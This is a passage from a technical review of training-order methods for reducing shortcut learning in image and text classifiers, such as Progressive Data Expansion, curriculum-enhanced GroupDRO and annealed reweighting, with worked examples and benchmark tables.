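### Examples that the network already gets right

A simpler explanation is that examples the network already classifies confidently barely change its weights. The weight $r$ of an example in the gradient falls quickly as its margin, $y f(x)$, grows:

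| Margin | Weight $r$ |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

Suppose the warm-up ends with a core contribution of $C = 5$ and no shortcut contribution, $S = 0$. Ignoring noise, every new example then has a margin of 5, whether or not it follows the shortcut. If 98% of examples follow the shortcut, the shortcut gradient is about 75 times weaker than in an untrained network. With the feature strengths from the simulations and a starting response of 0.1, the shortcut would start growing rapidly after roughly 780 steps instead of 10.

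Learning the core feature first also gives it an advantage, because the gradient on a filter grows with the square of its response. If a single filter carries the core feature, its response has to be about 8.5 to give $C = 5$ with $b_c = 0.2$. The gradient on that filter is then about 60 times larger than the gradient on a shortcut filter with a response of 0.1, so training reduces the remaining loss mainly by strengthening the core feature. In ordinary training, the shortcut is learned first and gets this advantage instead, so the core feature is strengthened very little once the shortcut has removed most of the loss.

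The protection is incomplete because margins vary between images. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new images have a margin of 5 and the other 100 have a margin of 0. The 900 easy images have a combined weight of 6 and the 100 hard ones a combined weight of 50, so a tenth of the images supply 89% of the total weight. If 97 of the 100 hard images are consistent with the shortcut, they push the network towards using it.

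The important margin is therefore the one on new images before the network trains on them. A large network can reach wide margins on 224 warm-up images by memorizing them, but this doesn't widen its margins on new images. On Waterbirds, average accuracy after the warm-up was 91.9%. If the network did about as well on the remaining training images, it misclassified about 8% of them, and each of these had a weight above ½.

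This explanation fits the simulations, in which the pace of expansion made a large difference and the reset made little. The full dataset has about 200 contradicting examples, so a strictly balanced warm-up set has about 400 of the 10,000. Adding the rest at once raises the shortcut share from 0.5 to 0.98 before the network can fit the harder examples in small portions. But gradual expansion lowered overall accuracy to 93.0%, compared with 99.0% when all the data arrived at once, because the shortcut is right for 98% of the examples.

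Deng and colleagues did not report margins, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. One could test it by varying the length of the warm-up and measuring the margin on each new image just before adding it to the training set. If the explanation is right, the shortcut should grow more slowly when these margins are wider, even after a momentum reset.

### Small additions and a low learning rate

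Two experiments on Waterbirds varied the expansion stage itself. One changed the number of images per addition, and the other changed the learning rate after the warm-up:

| Images per addition | Learning rate after warm-up | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 89.9 ± 0.5% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 90.3 ± 0.3% | 92.4% |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 88.1 ± 0.8% | 93.4% |
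| 10 | 0.01 | 85.4 ± 3.1% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 89.4 ± 0.7% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 89.5 ± 0.2% | 92.1% |

Adding five or ten images at a time gave nearly the same result. Adding 50 at a time lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points and raised average accuracy by 1.0. After five additions of 50 images, the training set has 474 images and a shortcut share of about 0.59, compared with 0.53 after five additions of 10. The drop in worst-group accuracy is consistent with the network relying more on the shortcut as the data become less balanced, but it is small, and Deng and colleagues do not say after how many additions they selected each network.

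The learning rate mattered more. All three lower rates ended between 89.4% and 90.3%, at least 4 points above the unchanged rate of 0.01.

At the lowest learning rate, the network scored 3.5 points higher than at the end of the warm-up, but this gain is hard to attribute to the added images. For gradients of the same size, 1,000 updates at 0.00001 move the weights no further than one update at 0.01, so the network can hardly have learned much from the new images.

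The lower learning rate could improve the score by itself, because large updates keep moving the weights away from a good solution. Batch normalization is another possible cause. ResNet-50 rescales its internal signals during training and stores running averages of them to use at test time. These averages keep updating even when the weights barely change, and according to Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, re-estimating them can measurably change performance.

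The 2023 experiments did not include a control trained only on the balanced subset with the same cut. That control would show whether the gain depends on the added images.

Research on language models suggests that the low learning rate may also limit how well the model fits the added data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) analyses training runs in which a new kind of data replaces the old one near the end. In these runs, the final loss on the new data is lowest when the learning rate starts to fall only after those data enter training. In Progressive Data Expansion, the rate falls before the first addition.

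The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a related experiment in which developers raised the proportion of carefully selected data over the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell. It slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling throughout the run, and the developers conjecture that the rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

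If the same holds for image classifiers, the low rate preserves early learning partly by keeping the network from learning much from later data. That would slow the growth of the shortcut but also defeat the purpose of adding the data.

### Keeping the balanced examples in the training set

Progressive Data Expansion never removes the warm-up examples, so the network keeps training on images that contradict the shortcut. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate what can happen when such examples disappear. They trained small networks to classify eight patterns, each with three binary features. One feature gave the right label for six patterns and the wrong label for the other two, the exceptions.

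The networks had 32 hidden units and were trained on 240 examples in five blocks. For one group, exceptions made up half of the first block, and their share fell to zero by the last block. This resembles a balanced start followed by increasingly unbalanced data. A second group was trained on the same number of examples of each pattern, but with exceptions held at 25% throughout. At the end, the first group's accuracy on exceptions was 12.9 percentage points lower than the second group's.

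The loss relative to the constant mixture disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with one extra block of 48 examples, a quarter of them exceptions, at the end of every order. The networks had done worse because they had not seen an exception recently. Starting with many exceptions gave them no lasting advantage.

The opposite order did have a lasting benefit. Networks that began with only rule-following patterns and were then trained on more and more exceptions scored 6.3 points higher on exceptions than those trained on the constant mixture, and 4.0 points higher after the extra block. However, the test used the same eight patterns as the training, so it measured whether the networks had learned those particular exceptions, not whether they would recognize a new waterbird on land.

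For an expansion schedule, this makes the retained examples a plausible safeguard, but their influence shrinks as the dataset grows.

### When the starting point should stop mattering

If training continued indefinitely on the full dataset, would it still matter that the network had started on a balanced subset? For some models it would not. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression, which applies the logistic loss to a linear model. They assumed separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. With a sufficiently small learning rate and no weight decay, the weights after $t$ steps are

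$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than the first term. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

The result holds from any starting point because the loss on separable data never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights and the initial weights become negligible by comparison. Late in training, nearly all the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, which determine the final direction of the weights. The theorem is still standard, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates it and describes late training as a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

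For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, a core feature of strength 0.2 and a shortcut of strength 1, with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. The margin condition is $0.2w_c + w_s \ge 1$ for examples consistent with the shortcut and $0.2w_c - w_s \ge 1$ for examples that contradict it. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both conditions is $w_c = 5$ and $w_s = 0$, which ignores the shortcut. The shortcut share does not affect this result, because a single contradicting example is enough to impose the second condition. Ordinary training and an expansion schedule would both reach this solution.

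Memorization changes the answer but not its independence from the starting point. Suppose each of $M$ contradicting examples also has a unique detail of strength 1, such as an odd-looking branch, that the model can use to memorize it. If the consistent examples have no such details, minimizing the length of the weights gives

$$0.2\,w_c = \frac{1+4M}{26+4M}, \qquad w_s = \frac{25}{26+4M}.$$

The margin on a new contradicting example, which has none of the memorized details, is $0.2w_c - w_s$:

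| Contradicting examples in training | Shortcut weight | Margin on a new contradicting example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

With fewer than six examples that contradict the shortcut, the model memorizes them, relies on the shortcut for everything else and misclassifies new exceptions. With more than six, it classifies new exceptions correctly. In both cases, a balanced warm-up makes no difference in the long run if training ends on the same data with or without it.

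This convergence can be very slow, though. For almost every dataset, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, roughly as $1/t$. A model can have almost no training loss while its weights still reflect where it started, so a schedule could keep its advantage throughout any realistic training run.

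The limit also depends on the loss and the optimizer. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that with losses that have a finite minimum, such as squared error, gradient descent can end at different solutions from different starting points. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, change the solution.

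The optimizer can affect how well a network learns a rare pattern. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), accuracy on a pattern that applied to 10% of the examples was 55.6% with momentum, 56.0% with Adam and 67.6% with a newer optimizer called Muon. A schedule that works with one optimizer may therefore need retesting with another.

The theorem shows that early learning does not always persist once unbalanced data arrive. Deep networks have many minima, however, so the theorem does not imply that they lose the effects of a balanced start.

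### When a curriculum has a lasting effect

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) works out when the order of the data changes the final result in a simple model. A fixed "teacher" network labels the examples using only some of the inputs, and a single-layer "student" network learns from them. The other inputs are random noise. The noise has a variance of 1 in hard examples and zero in easy ones, so the student can learn from the easy examples which inputs matter.

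In the main analysis of a single pass through the data, the student learned fastest when the easy examples came first, but final accuracy improved only modestly. The advantage also depended on small initial weights. With large initial weights, starting with the hard examples could work best.

Most networks are trained on each example many times. When the student instead trained to convergence on one part of the data and then on the next, the order had no effect. The loss was convex and included weight decay, so it had a single minimum, and the final part of the data determined its location. In an expansion schedule, the final training set is the full dataset, so the same student would end with the same weights as under ordinary training.

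To make the first stage count, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty that ties the new weights $W_2$ to the weights $W_1$ from the end of that stage:

$$L_2(W_2) + \frac{\gamma_{12}}{2}\lVert W_2 - W_1\rVert^2.$$

The constant $\gamma_{12}$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, training on the easy examples first improved final accuracy, most clearly when only a small fraction of the inputs mattered. When more than half of the inputs mattered, splitting the data into stages could do more harm than good. The penalty also helped a single-layer network classify small photographs placed next to distracting ones.

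The irrelevant inputs in this model are noise that does not predict the label, so the results do not directly cover shortcuts. But the penalty is a more explicit way to preserve a balanced warm-up than momentum. At the new minimum, the change in each weight equals the remaining pull of the data divided by $\gamma_{12}$, however long training continues. The penalty also restrains useful changes, so a network that had learned the core feature poorly during the warm-up would be harder to improve. Progressive Data Expansion has no such penalty, and its weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their values after the warm-up.

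### How the effect of data order depends on model size

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) looked for lasting effects of early data in larger networks. They compared models that trained on their target task from the start with models that first trained on something else. Both groups then went through the same second phase, in which three of every four updates used the target data and the fourth used other data. Harwani and Zheng did not reset the optimizer or the learning rate between the phases.

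The image experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on three datasets of small greyscale images, including handwritten digits. The harmful first phase was 30,000 updates on real images with random labels. After another 120,000 updates, small networks were still clearly less accurate than networks of the same size that had started on the correct labels. This gap shrank sharply with width and nearly disappeared in the widest networks.

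Early training therefore had a lasting effect on the small networks, even though by then they had mostly lost the random labels they had learned. Harwani and Zheng also compared the units that responded most strongly at the end of each phase. These overlapped more in small networks, which suggests that they had to reuse units the early data had already shaped, while wide networks could use others.

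The effect appeared in their language models at all three sizes, 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish had a higher final loss on English than models that spent it on English, although English made up 75% of the second half for all of them. The amount of training data grew with the model, from about 0.3 to 1.4 billion bytes, so the larger models had more to learn as well as more capacity.

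However, the comparison varies both the order and the amount of data. A model that began with English trained on it for 87.5% of its updates, compared with 37.5% for a model that began with something else. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was long enough for training to largely converge, but some of the gap could still come from seeing less English. The imbalance was smaller in the image experiments, at 120,000 target updates compared with 90,000.

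Including some of the later data from the start reduced the harm. The researchers replaced 30% of the language models' updates throughout training with examples from a fixed tenth of the English data. This lowered the final English loss of the 1-billion-parameter models for every alternative first phase. A balanced warm-up similarly includes examples from every group, so later additions mainly change the proportions.

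*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that data order mattered more in smaller models. It compared random order with three linguistic orderings of the same text, including one by the age at which people usually learn the words. All the models went through the same broad phases of learning, but in the smaller ones the linguistic orderings made late training more stable and could preserve accuracy on some tests.

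None of these experiments measures whether a good early solution survives later unbalanced data. But if a helpful first phase affects wide networks as little as a harmful one does, a balanced warm-up would lose its influence most easily in networks with spare capacity. The ResNet-50 in the Waterbirds experiments has spare capacity, with about 25 million parameters for 4,795 training images. Deng and colleagues used only this size of network on the image benchmarks, so their results do not show how the effect of the warm-up changes with network size.

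## Expanding by difficulty, or by fading weights

Progressive Data Expansion adds examples at random within each group. Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO, which Barbalau proposed in 2024, chooses them by difficulty and draws equally often from shortcut-consistent and shortcut-contradicting examples throughout training. Annealed reweighting, a 2020 method for language models, trains on every example from the first step and instead changes how much each one counts.

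### Stages sorted by difficulty

Barbalau's algorithm starts from a training set already split into a consistent side and a contradicting side. It then works as follows:

1. Train a separate network of the same design on the full dataset for one epoch, and record its loss on every example.
2. Sort the consistent examples from highest loss to lowest, and the contradicting examples from lowest to highest.
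3. Take the first 20% of the contradicting examples and the same number of consistent ones, and train the main network on them for eight passes with GroupDRO.
4. Repeat with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the contradicting examples, always with equally many consistent ones.
5. Train on the full dataset with GroupDRO, drawing equally often from the two sides.

Waterbirds has 240 contradicting images, which gives these stages:

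| Stage | Contradicting images | Consistent images | Shortcut share of the images drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 144 | 144 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 192 | 192 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 240 | 240 | 0.5 |
| Final | 240 | 4,555 | 0.5 |

The five stages process 11,520 images, equivalent to about 2.4 passes over the full dataset. In the final stage, the network trains on all 4,795 images, but each contradicting image comes up about 19 times as often as each consistent one. The schedule therefore never restores the natural imbalance of Waterbirds, so the final scores do not measure whether the network would retain its early learning under that imbalance.

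GroupDRO adds a second kind of balancing. At each step it multiplies the weight $q_g$ of a group by a factor that depends on the group's loss $L_g$, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the weights adjust. With $\eta = 0.01$, if one group's loss stays 1.0 above another's, its weight relative to the other group grows by about 1% per step, or by a factor of about 2.7 over 100 steps. Barbalau uses this rule in the early stages because the two sides differ in difficulty, and expects at most a slight bias in the opposite direction from the shortcut.

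The two sorting orders probably select for the same property, even though they look contradictory. After one epoch on Waterbirds, a network relies mostly on the background, so consistent images with a high loss and contradicting images with a low loss are both likely to have unclear backgrounds. The first stage would therefore contain the images with the least clear backgrounds, and later stages would add images with clearer lakes and forests.

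### The same algorithm on CelebA and CivilComments

On CelebA, the contradicting side (non-blond women and blond men) has 73,016 images, nearly as many as the consistent side, so drawing equally from both sides hardly changes the data. Blond men would still make up only about 1% of the draws, and the blond class would still be about 93% women. Only GroupDRO's weights correct this imbalance.

The order could also delay the blond men, on whom ordinary networks do worst, because the schedule takes the easiest contradicting examples first. The first stage has 14,603 contradicting images and the same number of consistent ones, and nearly all the contradicting ones are probably non-blond women. If the hardest consistent images are mostly blond women, almost everyone in this stage is a woman, and gender cannot help the network predict hair colour.

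CivilComments has no clear division into consistent and contradicting comments, so Barbalau counts a comment as contradicting if the first network misclassifies it. With two labels, this means the network gives the correct label a probability below 0.5. The easiest misclassified comments are just below that threshold, and the hardest correctly classified ones are just above it. Training therefore starts with the comments the first network is least certain about, whether or not the mention of an identity causes the uncertainty.

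### What the scores isolate

Barbalau followed the experimental setup of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The scores for ordinary training and GroupDRO match that benchmark's to the decimal. A revision of Barbalau's paper from March 2026 reports the same results as the 2024 version. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the spread over three runs, and adds two other methods from the benchmark:

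| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 63.7 ± 1.1 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |
| Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO | 84.8 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 73.5 ± 0.2 |
| Same, but easy consistent examples first | 84.3 ± 0.7 | 89.4 ± 0.7 | 71.4 ± 0.8 |
| GroupDRO with an easy-first curriculum | 49.4 ± 4.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
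| Fixed reweighting | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 89.7 ± 0.2 | 72.5 ± 0.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 69.6 ± 0.2 |

The curriculum improved on GroupDRO by 6.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.9 on CivilComments and 0.8 on CelebA, though the CelebA gain is about the same size as the spread between runs. Barbalau says these results beat the state of the art. But in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, fixed reweighting, which needs no curriculum, did better on Waterbirds and about equally well on CelebA.

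The gain on Waterbirds also depends on a weak baseline. Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% with GroupDRO under standard settings, 84.6% with weight decay 10,000 times stronger, and 86.0% with early stopping. The curriculum's 84.8% is within the range GroupDRO alone reaches with suitable settings.

All the benchmark's scores in the table are optimistic because Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to estimate each method's best possible performance. Barbalau adopted their tuning procedure and also selected by worst-group accuracy. These scores are therefore hard to compare with those of Progressive Data Expansion, for which Deng and colleagues used validation data.

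Reversing the order of the consistent examples lowered performance by 0.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, both within the spread. On CivilComments, it lowered performance by 2.1 points. There, the reversed order starts with the most obvious of the correctly classified comments instead of the most uncertain, so the two versions begin with very different data.

Starting with hard consistent examples also conflicts with the advice of Mulchandani and Kim, who recommend removing the hardest examples that contain the shortcut. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because an image can be hard for two reasons. The background may be unclear, in which case the network learns little about the shortcut from the image, or the bird may be hard to recognize against an obvious lake, in which case the network is more likely to rely on the lake. A single loss value does not distinguish the two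 cases, which could explain why the order made so little difference on Waterbirds.

Barbalau tested neither the curriculum with randomly ordered examples nor GroupDRO with equal draws from the two sides but no early stages. Without the second control, it is unclear how much of the 6.2-point gain comes from the curriculum rather than the balanced final stage.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining can benefit from balanced data, but that worst-group accuracy can fall when networks train for longer on data balanced by repeating rare examples or giving them more weight. It fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, and on Waterbirds, giving rare groups more weight caused a mild decrease. Barbalau's final stage also repeats the contradicting images, so its score may depend on when training stops.

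### How the easy-first curriculum failed

Barbalau's easy-first curriculum did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, even though it used GroupDRO. The expected explanation is that the network learned the shortcut from the easy examples and never recovered, but the average accuracies suggest a different explanation for CelebA.

Average accuracy there was 86.7%, with no variation between runs, and worst-group accuracy was zero. On the training images, labelling everyone non-blond would give 85% and judging hair colour by gender would give 55%, so the network seems to have predicted the more common label for every image. On CivilComments, the average was 82.0%, again with no variation and a worst-group accuracy of zero, as one would expect if the network never flagged a comment.

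On Waterbirds, the easy-first network scored 67.8% on average and 49.4% on the worst group. A background-only classifier would score zero on the worst group, so this network had learned something about birds, but less than it would have from ordinary training. Barbalau does not give the stage sizes of the easy-first curriculum, which makes the cause of the low scores harder to identify. This version failed badly, but the results are weak evidence that it failed by fixing the shortcut in the weights.

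The more informative comparison is with the version of Barbalau's method that also starts with easy consistent examples but pairs them with an equal number of contradicting ones. That version reached 84.3%, 89.4% and 71.4% on the three datasets. Easy consistent examples are evidently harmless at the start if there are enough contradicting examples alongside them.

An experiment on artificial images separates difficulty from balance more directly. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks had to recognize four shapes, with four textures as the shortcut. When texture strongly predicted shape, a small convolutional network trained normally was right on 89.4% of images where the two matched and 5.6% where they conflicted. Starting training with random textures raised accuracy on the conflicting images to 81.2% and lowered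 it on the matching ones only to 87.7%.

Some networks instead started with degraded images in which texture still predicted the shape. This helped less than making the texture less predictive. A small vision transformer also relied on texture, scoring 3.8% on conflicting images after normal training. A curriculum that began with a mixture of simplified images emphasizing shape raised its score to 64.3%.

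But an easy-first order does not always hurt. *Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2022) ranked language examples by how a model's predictions on them changed during training. The resulting curricula improved some results on unfamiliar kinds of data and on other languages by up to 8.5%. Rubruck and colleagues found that networks benefited from starting with rule-following examples, and people showed the same benefit. How well an easy-first order works therefore depends on what makes the early examples easy.

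### Fading the weights instead of adding data

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used weights to reduce the influence of shortcut-consistent examples without knowing the shortcut. They first trained a "shallow" model, a copy of the main model, on very little data. For MultiNLI, they trained it on 2,000 sentence pairs, going through them three times. They then used this model to score the remaining pairs.

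The method assumes that a large pretrained model picks up superficial patterns first. To check this, Utama and colleagues added a number to some MultiNLI examples, and the number usually indicated the example's correct label. Early in training, the model was right on nearly every test example whose number indicated the correct label and wrong on nearly every one whose number indicated a wrong label. The procedure is not completely reliable, since one shallow model in a test with ten random seeds learned nothing and guessed at random.

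The bias score $b_i$ is the probability that the shallow model gives to the correct label of example $i$, so a high score marks an example that the shortcut probably solves. If the main model gives the correct label a probability of $p_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -(1-b_i)\log p_i.$$

An example with a score of 0.90 thus has a weight of 0.10. These low weights also discard useful information, so Utama and colleagues fade them during training. If $b_{i,j}$ is the shallow model's probability for label $j$, the faded value at step $t$ of $T$ is

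$$b_{i,j}^{(t)} = \frac{b_{i,j}^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_k b_{i,k}^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-a).$$

The exponent $\alpha_t$ decreases linearly from 1 to an end value $a$. At $\alpha_t = 0$, every label gets the same faded probability, so every example has the same weight and training is equivalent to ordinary training with a smaller loss.

For example, suppose the shallow model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and each of the other two labels 0.05. Halfway to full fading, at $\alpha = 0.5$, the score becomes

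$$\frac{\sqrt{0.90}}{\sqrt{0.90}+2\sqrt{0.05}} = \frac{0.949}{1.396} = 0.68,$$

and the weight rises from 0.10 to 0.32. The table compares this example with a shortcut-contradicting one, for which the shallow model gives 0.90 to a wrong label and 0.05 to the correct one. The last column assumes that 95% of the training examples are like the consistent one and 5% like the contradicting one, and counts each by its weight:

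| Exponent | Weight, consistent | Weight, contradicting | Weighted shortcut share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Fading the weights raises the effective shortcut share much as adding unbalanced data would. But in this example the share starts at 0.67, so the shortcut still predicts the label in the earliest steps. The formula doesn't guarantee that the initial weights balance the data exactly.

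### What annealing gained and lost

Utama and colleagues used an end value of 0.8 in their main experiments, so the weights faded only slightly. They tested BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on three tasks. Each has a challenge set on which a common shortcut fails:

- In MultiNLI, the shortcut is that sentences sharing many words usually agree. HANS contains pairs that share all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "cat caught a mouse" and "mouse caught a cat".
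- In FEVER, the model decides whether evidence supports a claim. Certain phrases in the claim, such as "refused to", give away the label, and the Symmetric challenge set removes this advantage.
- In QQP, the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Its challenge set, PAWS, includes many non-duplicates that share most of their words.

The scores are accuracies for MultiNLI and FEVER. For QQP they are F1 scores, which combine how many examples of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class:

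| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Annealed reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI, standard test | 84.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| HANS | 61.5 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| FEVER, standard test | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| FEVER Symmetric | 63.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| QQP, duplicates | 87.9 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.9 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 48.7 | 43.7 | 46.4 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 17.6 | 69.9 | 61.8 |

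Annealing improved both MultiNLI scores by about a point and made no real difference on FEVER. On QQP, it recovered part of what reweighting had lost on the standard test, but it lowered the score by 8.1 points on the PAWS non-duplicates, where the shortcut hurts performance most.

The improvement on HANS did not extend to other ways of using the scores. Utama and colleagues also applied annealing to a method that adds the shallow model's log-probabilities to the main model's during training, and to one that makes the main model less confident on examples with high scores. Annealing lowered HANS accuracy by 1.7 points with the first method and 0.6 with the second, and lowered the score on PAWS non-duplicates by 9.6 and 4.4 points.

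Utama and colleagues warn that a model may pick up the shortcut again as the weights fade. They tested this on QQP with end values from 1.0 down to 0.0, and scores on PAWS fell as the end value decreased. The trade-off remained reasonable down to about 0.6, but at 0.0 the model fell back to the level of ordinary training. They conclude that models can learn shortcuts from examples that gain influence only late in training, and recommend an end value of 0.6 or 0.8.

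This tests a complete return to the natural mixture more directly than the published runs of Progressive Data Expansion do, and the early advantage did not last. The result may not hold after a strictly balanced start, because the shortcut may already have been predictive under the initial weights. An end value of zero also makes the weights fade faster from the beginning, so the model spends less time on the contradicting examples. A fairer test would keep the initial weights fixed for a while, then fade them completely.

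### The 2025 retest with adapters

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Debiasing*, retested annealed reweighting in a paper that mainly argues for starting with shortcut-consistent examples. They trained adapters, small modules inserted into a pretrained model whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters had 0.81% as many trainable parameters as the full BERT model. Each cell gives accuracy on the standard test, then on the challenge set:

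| Task and challenge set | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Annealed reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI / HANS | 82.6 / 52.5 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 78.3 / 56.5 |
| FEVER / Symmetric | 86.5 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.0 | 80.2 / 58.1 |
| QQP / PAWS | 89.4 / 34.5 | 81.8 / 50.9 | 79.5 / 49.8 |

Annealing lowered accuracy on every challenge set. On HANS, it erased 3.5 of the 7.5 points that reweighting had gained and recovered only 0.8 of the 5.1 points lost on the standard test. On QQP, it lowered accuracy on both the standard test and the challenge set.

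Adapters' small number of trainable parameters could be one reason. Lee and colleagues found that adapters learn shortcut-consistent examples about as quickly as a model whose parameters are all trained, but learn other examples much more slowly. Fading the weights reduces the emphasis on examples that contradict the shortcut, possibly before an adapter has finished learning them.

Two other differences from the 2020 experiments could matter. Lee and colleagues took the bias scores from a much smaller model, with 4 million parameters, instead of a copy of BERT trained on little data. They also kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the standard test. This rule could favour late checkpoints, whose faded weights suit the standard test better than the challenge set. Lee and colleagues do not give the end value they used for annealing, so we cannot tell from the retest whether less fading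 would have avoided the loss.

### How the schedules compare

| | Shortcut information needed for training | Data at the start | Data at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progressive Data Expansion | Group of every example | Equal numbers from every group | Natural mixture, if the expansion is complete |
| Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO | Consistent or contradicting side of every example | Equal numbers from both sides | All data, drawn equally from both sides |
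| Annealed reweighting | None, since a shallow model supplies the scores | All data, with low weights for probable shortcut examples | Natural mixture only at an end value of zero |

Barbalau's method can replace shortcut labels with a first network's errors, as it does on CivilComments, but it still uses group labels to select a model. Annealed reweighting uses no shortcut labels during training, and Utama and colleagues tuned the shallow model using only training data. Choosing the end value is harder without a challenge set, because accuracy on the standard test usually rises with more fading. Only the PAWS scores showed that complete fading had brought the shortcut back.

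## When another training order does better

Training can also keep the data balanced throughout, start with shortcut-consistent examples and gradually move away from them, balance the data only in a last step (as in last-layer retraining), or leave the data unbalanced. Each has worked better than some alternative in experiments. Only last-layer retraining appears in the 2023 benchmark comparison with Progressive Data Expansion, so the evidence on the other three is indirect.

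### Balancing the gradients throughout

Zhao and colleagues observed on Colored MNIST that a fixed extra weight for rare examples loses its effect as the network memorizes them. Accuracy on digits with random colours rose sharply in the first few epochs and then declined, and changing the weight did not reverse the decline. Their remedy, gradient alignment, recalculates the weight in every batch.

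The pull of an example on the network is proportional to $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The method adds up this quantity separately for the two kinds of example and multiplies the loss on the consistent ones by

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_{\text{contradicting}} (1-p_i)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{consistent}} (1-p_i)}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the examples that are consistent with the shortcut and those that contradict it contribute equally to the gradient. Zhao and colleagues used 1.6 on Colored MNIST, so the consistent examples contributed 62.5% as much as the contradicting ones. In Deng and colleagues' two-class model, the shortcut grows in proportion to the difference between the two groups' total contributions. A balanced warm-up makes this difference small at the start of training, while gradient balancing controls it in every batch, however skewed the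 data are.

For example, a batch of 256 images with a shortcut share of 0.98 has about 251 consistent images and 5 contradicting ones. The table compares the weight on a consistent image under the two methods, with $\gamma = 1.6$ for both:

| Stage of training | $1-p$, consistent | $1-p$, contradicting | Fixed weight | Gradient balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
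| Consistent images learned | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.62 |
| Contradicting images memorized | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |

In the last row, the fixed weight gives the consistent images about six times as much influence on training as the contradicting ones. Gradient balancing cuts the consistent images' weight to a tenth, so training does little to push the network back toward the shortcut.

This makes the result less dependent on when training stops. The next table gives accuracy averaged over test data in which the shortcut is no help, when both methods know which training examples contradict the shortcut:

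| Dataset | Fixed weight, best epoch | Fixed weight, last epoch | Gradient balancing, best epoch | Gradient balancing, last epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST, share 0.95 | 91.5% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| Waterbirds variant, share 0.95 | 86.0% | 78.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| CelebA variant, share 0.99 | 90.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 91.8% |

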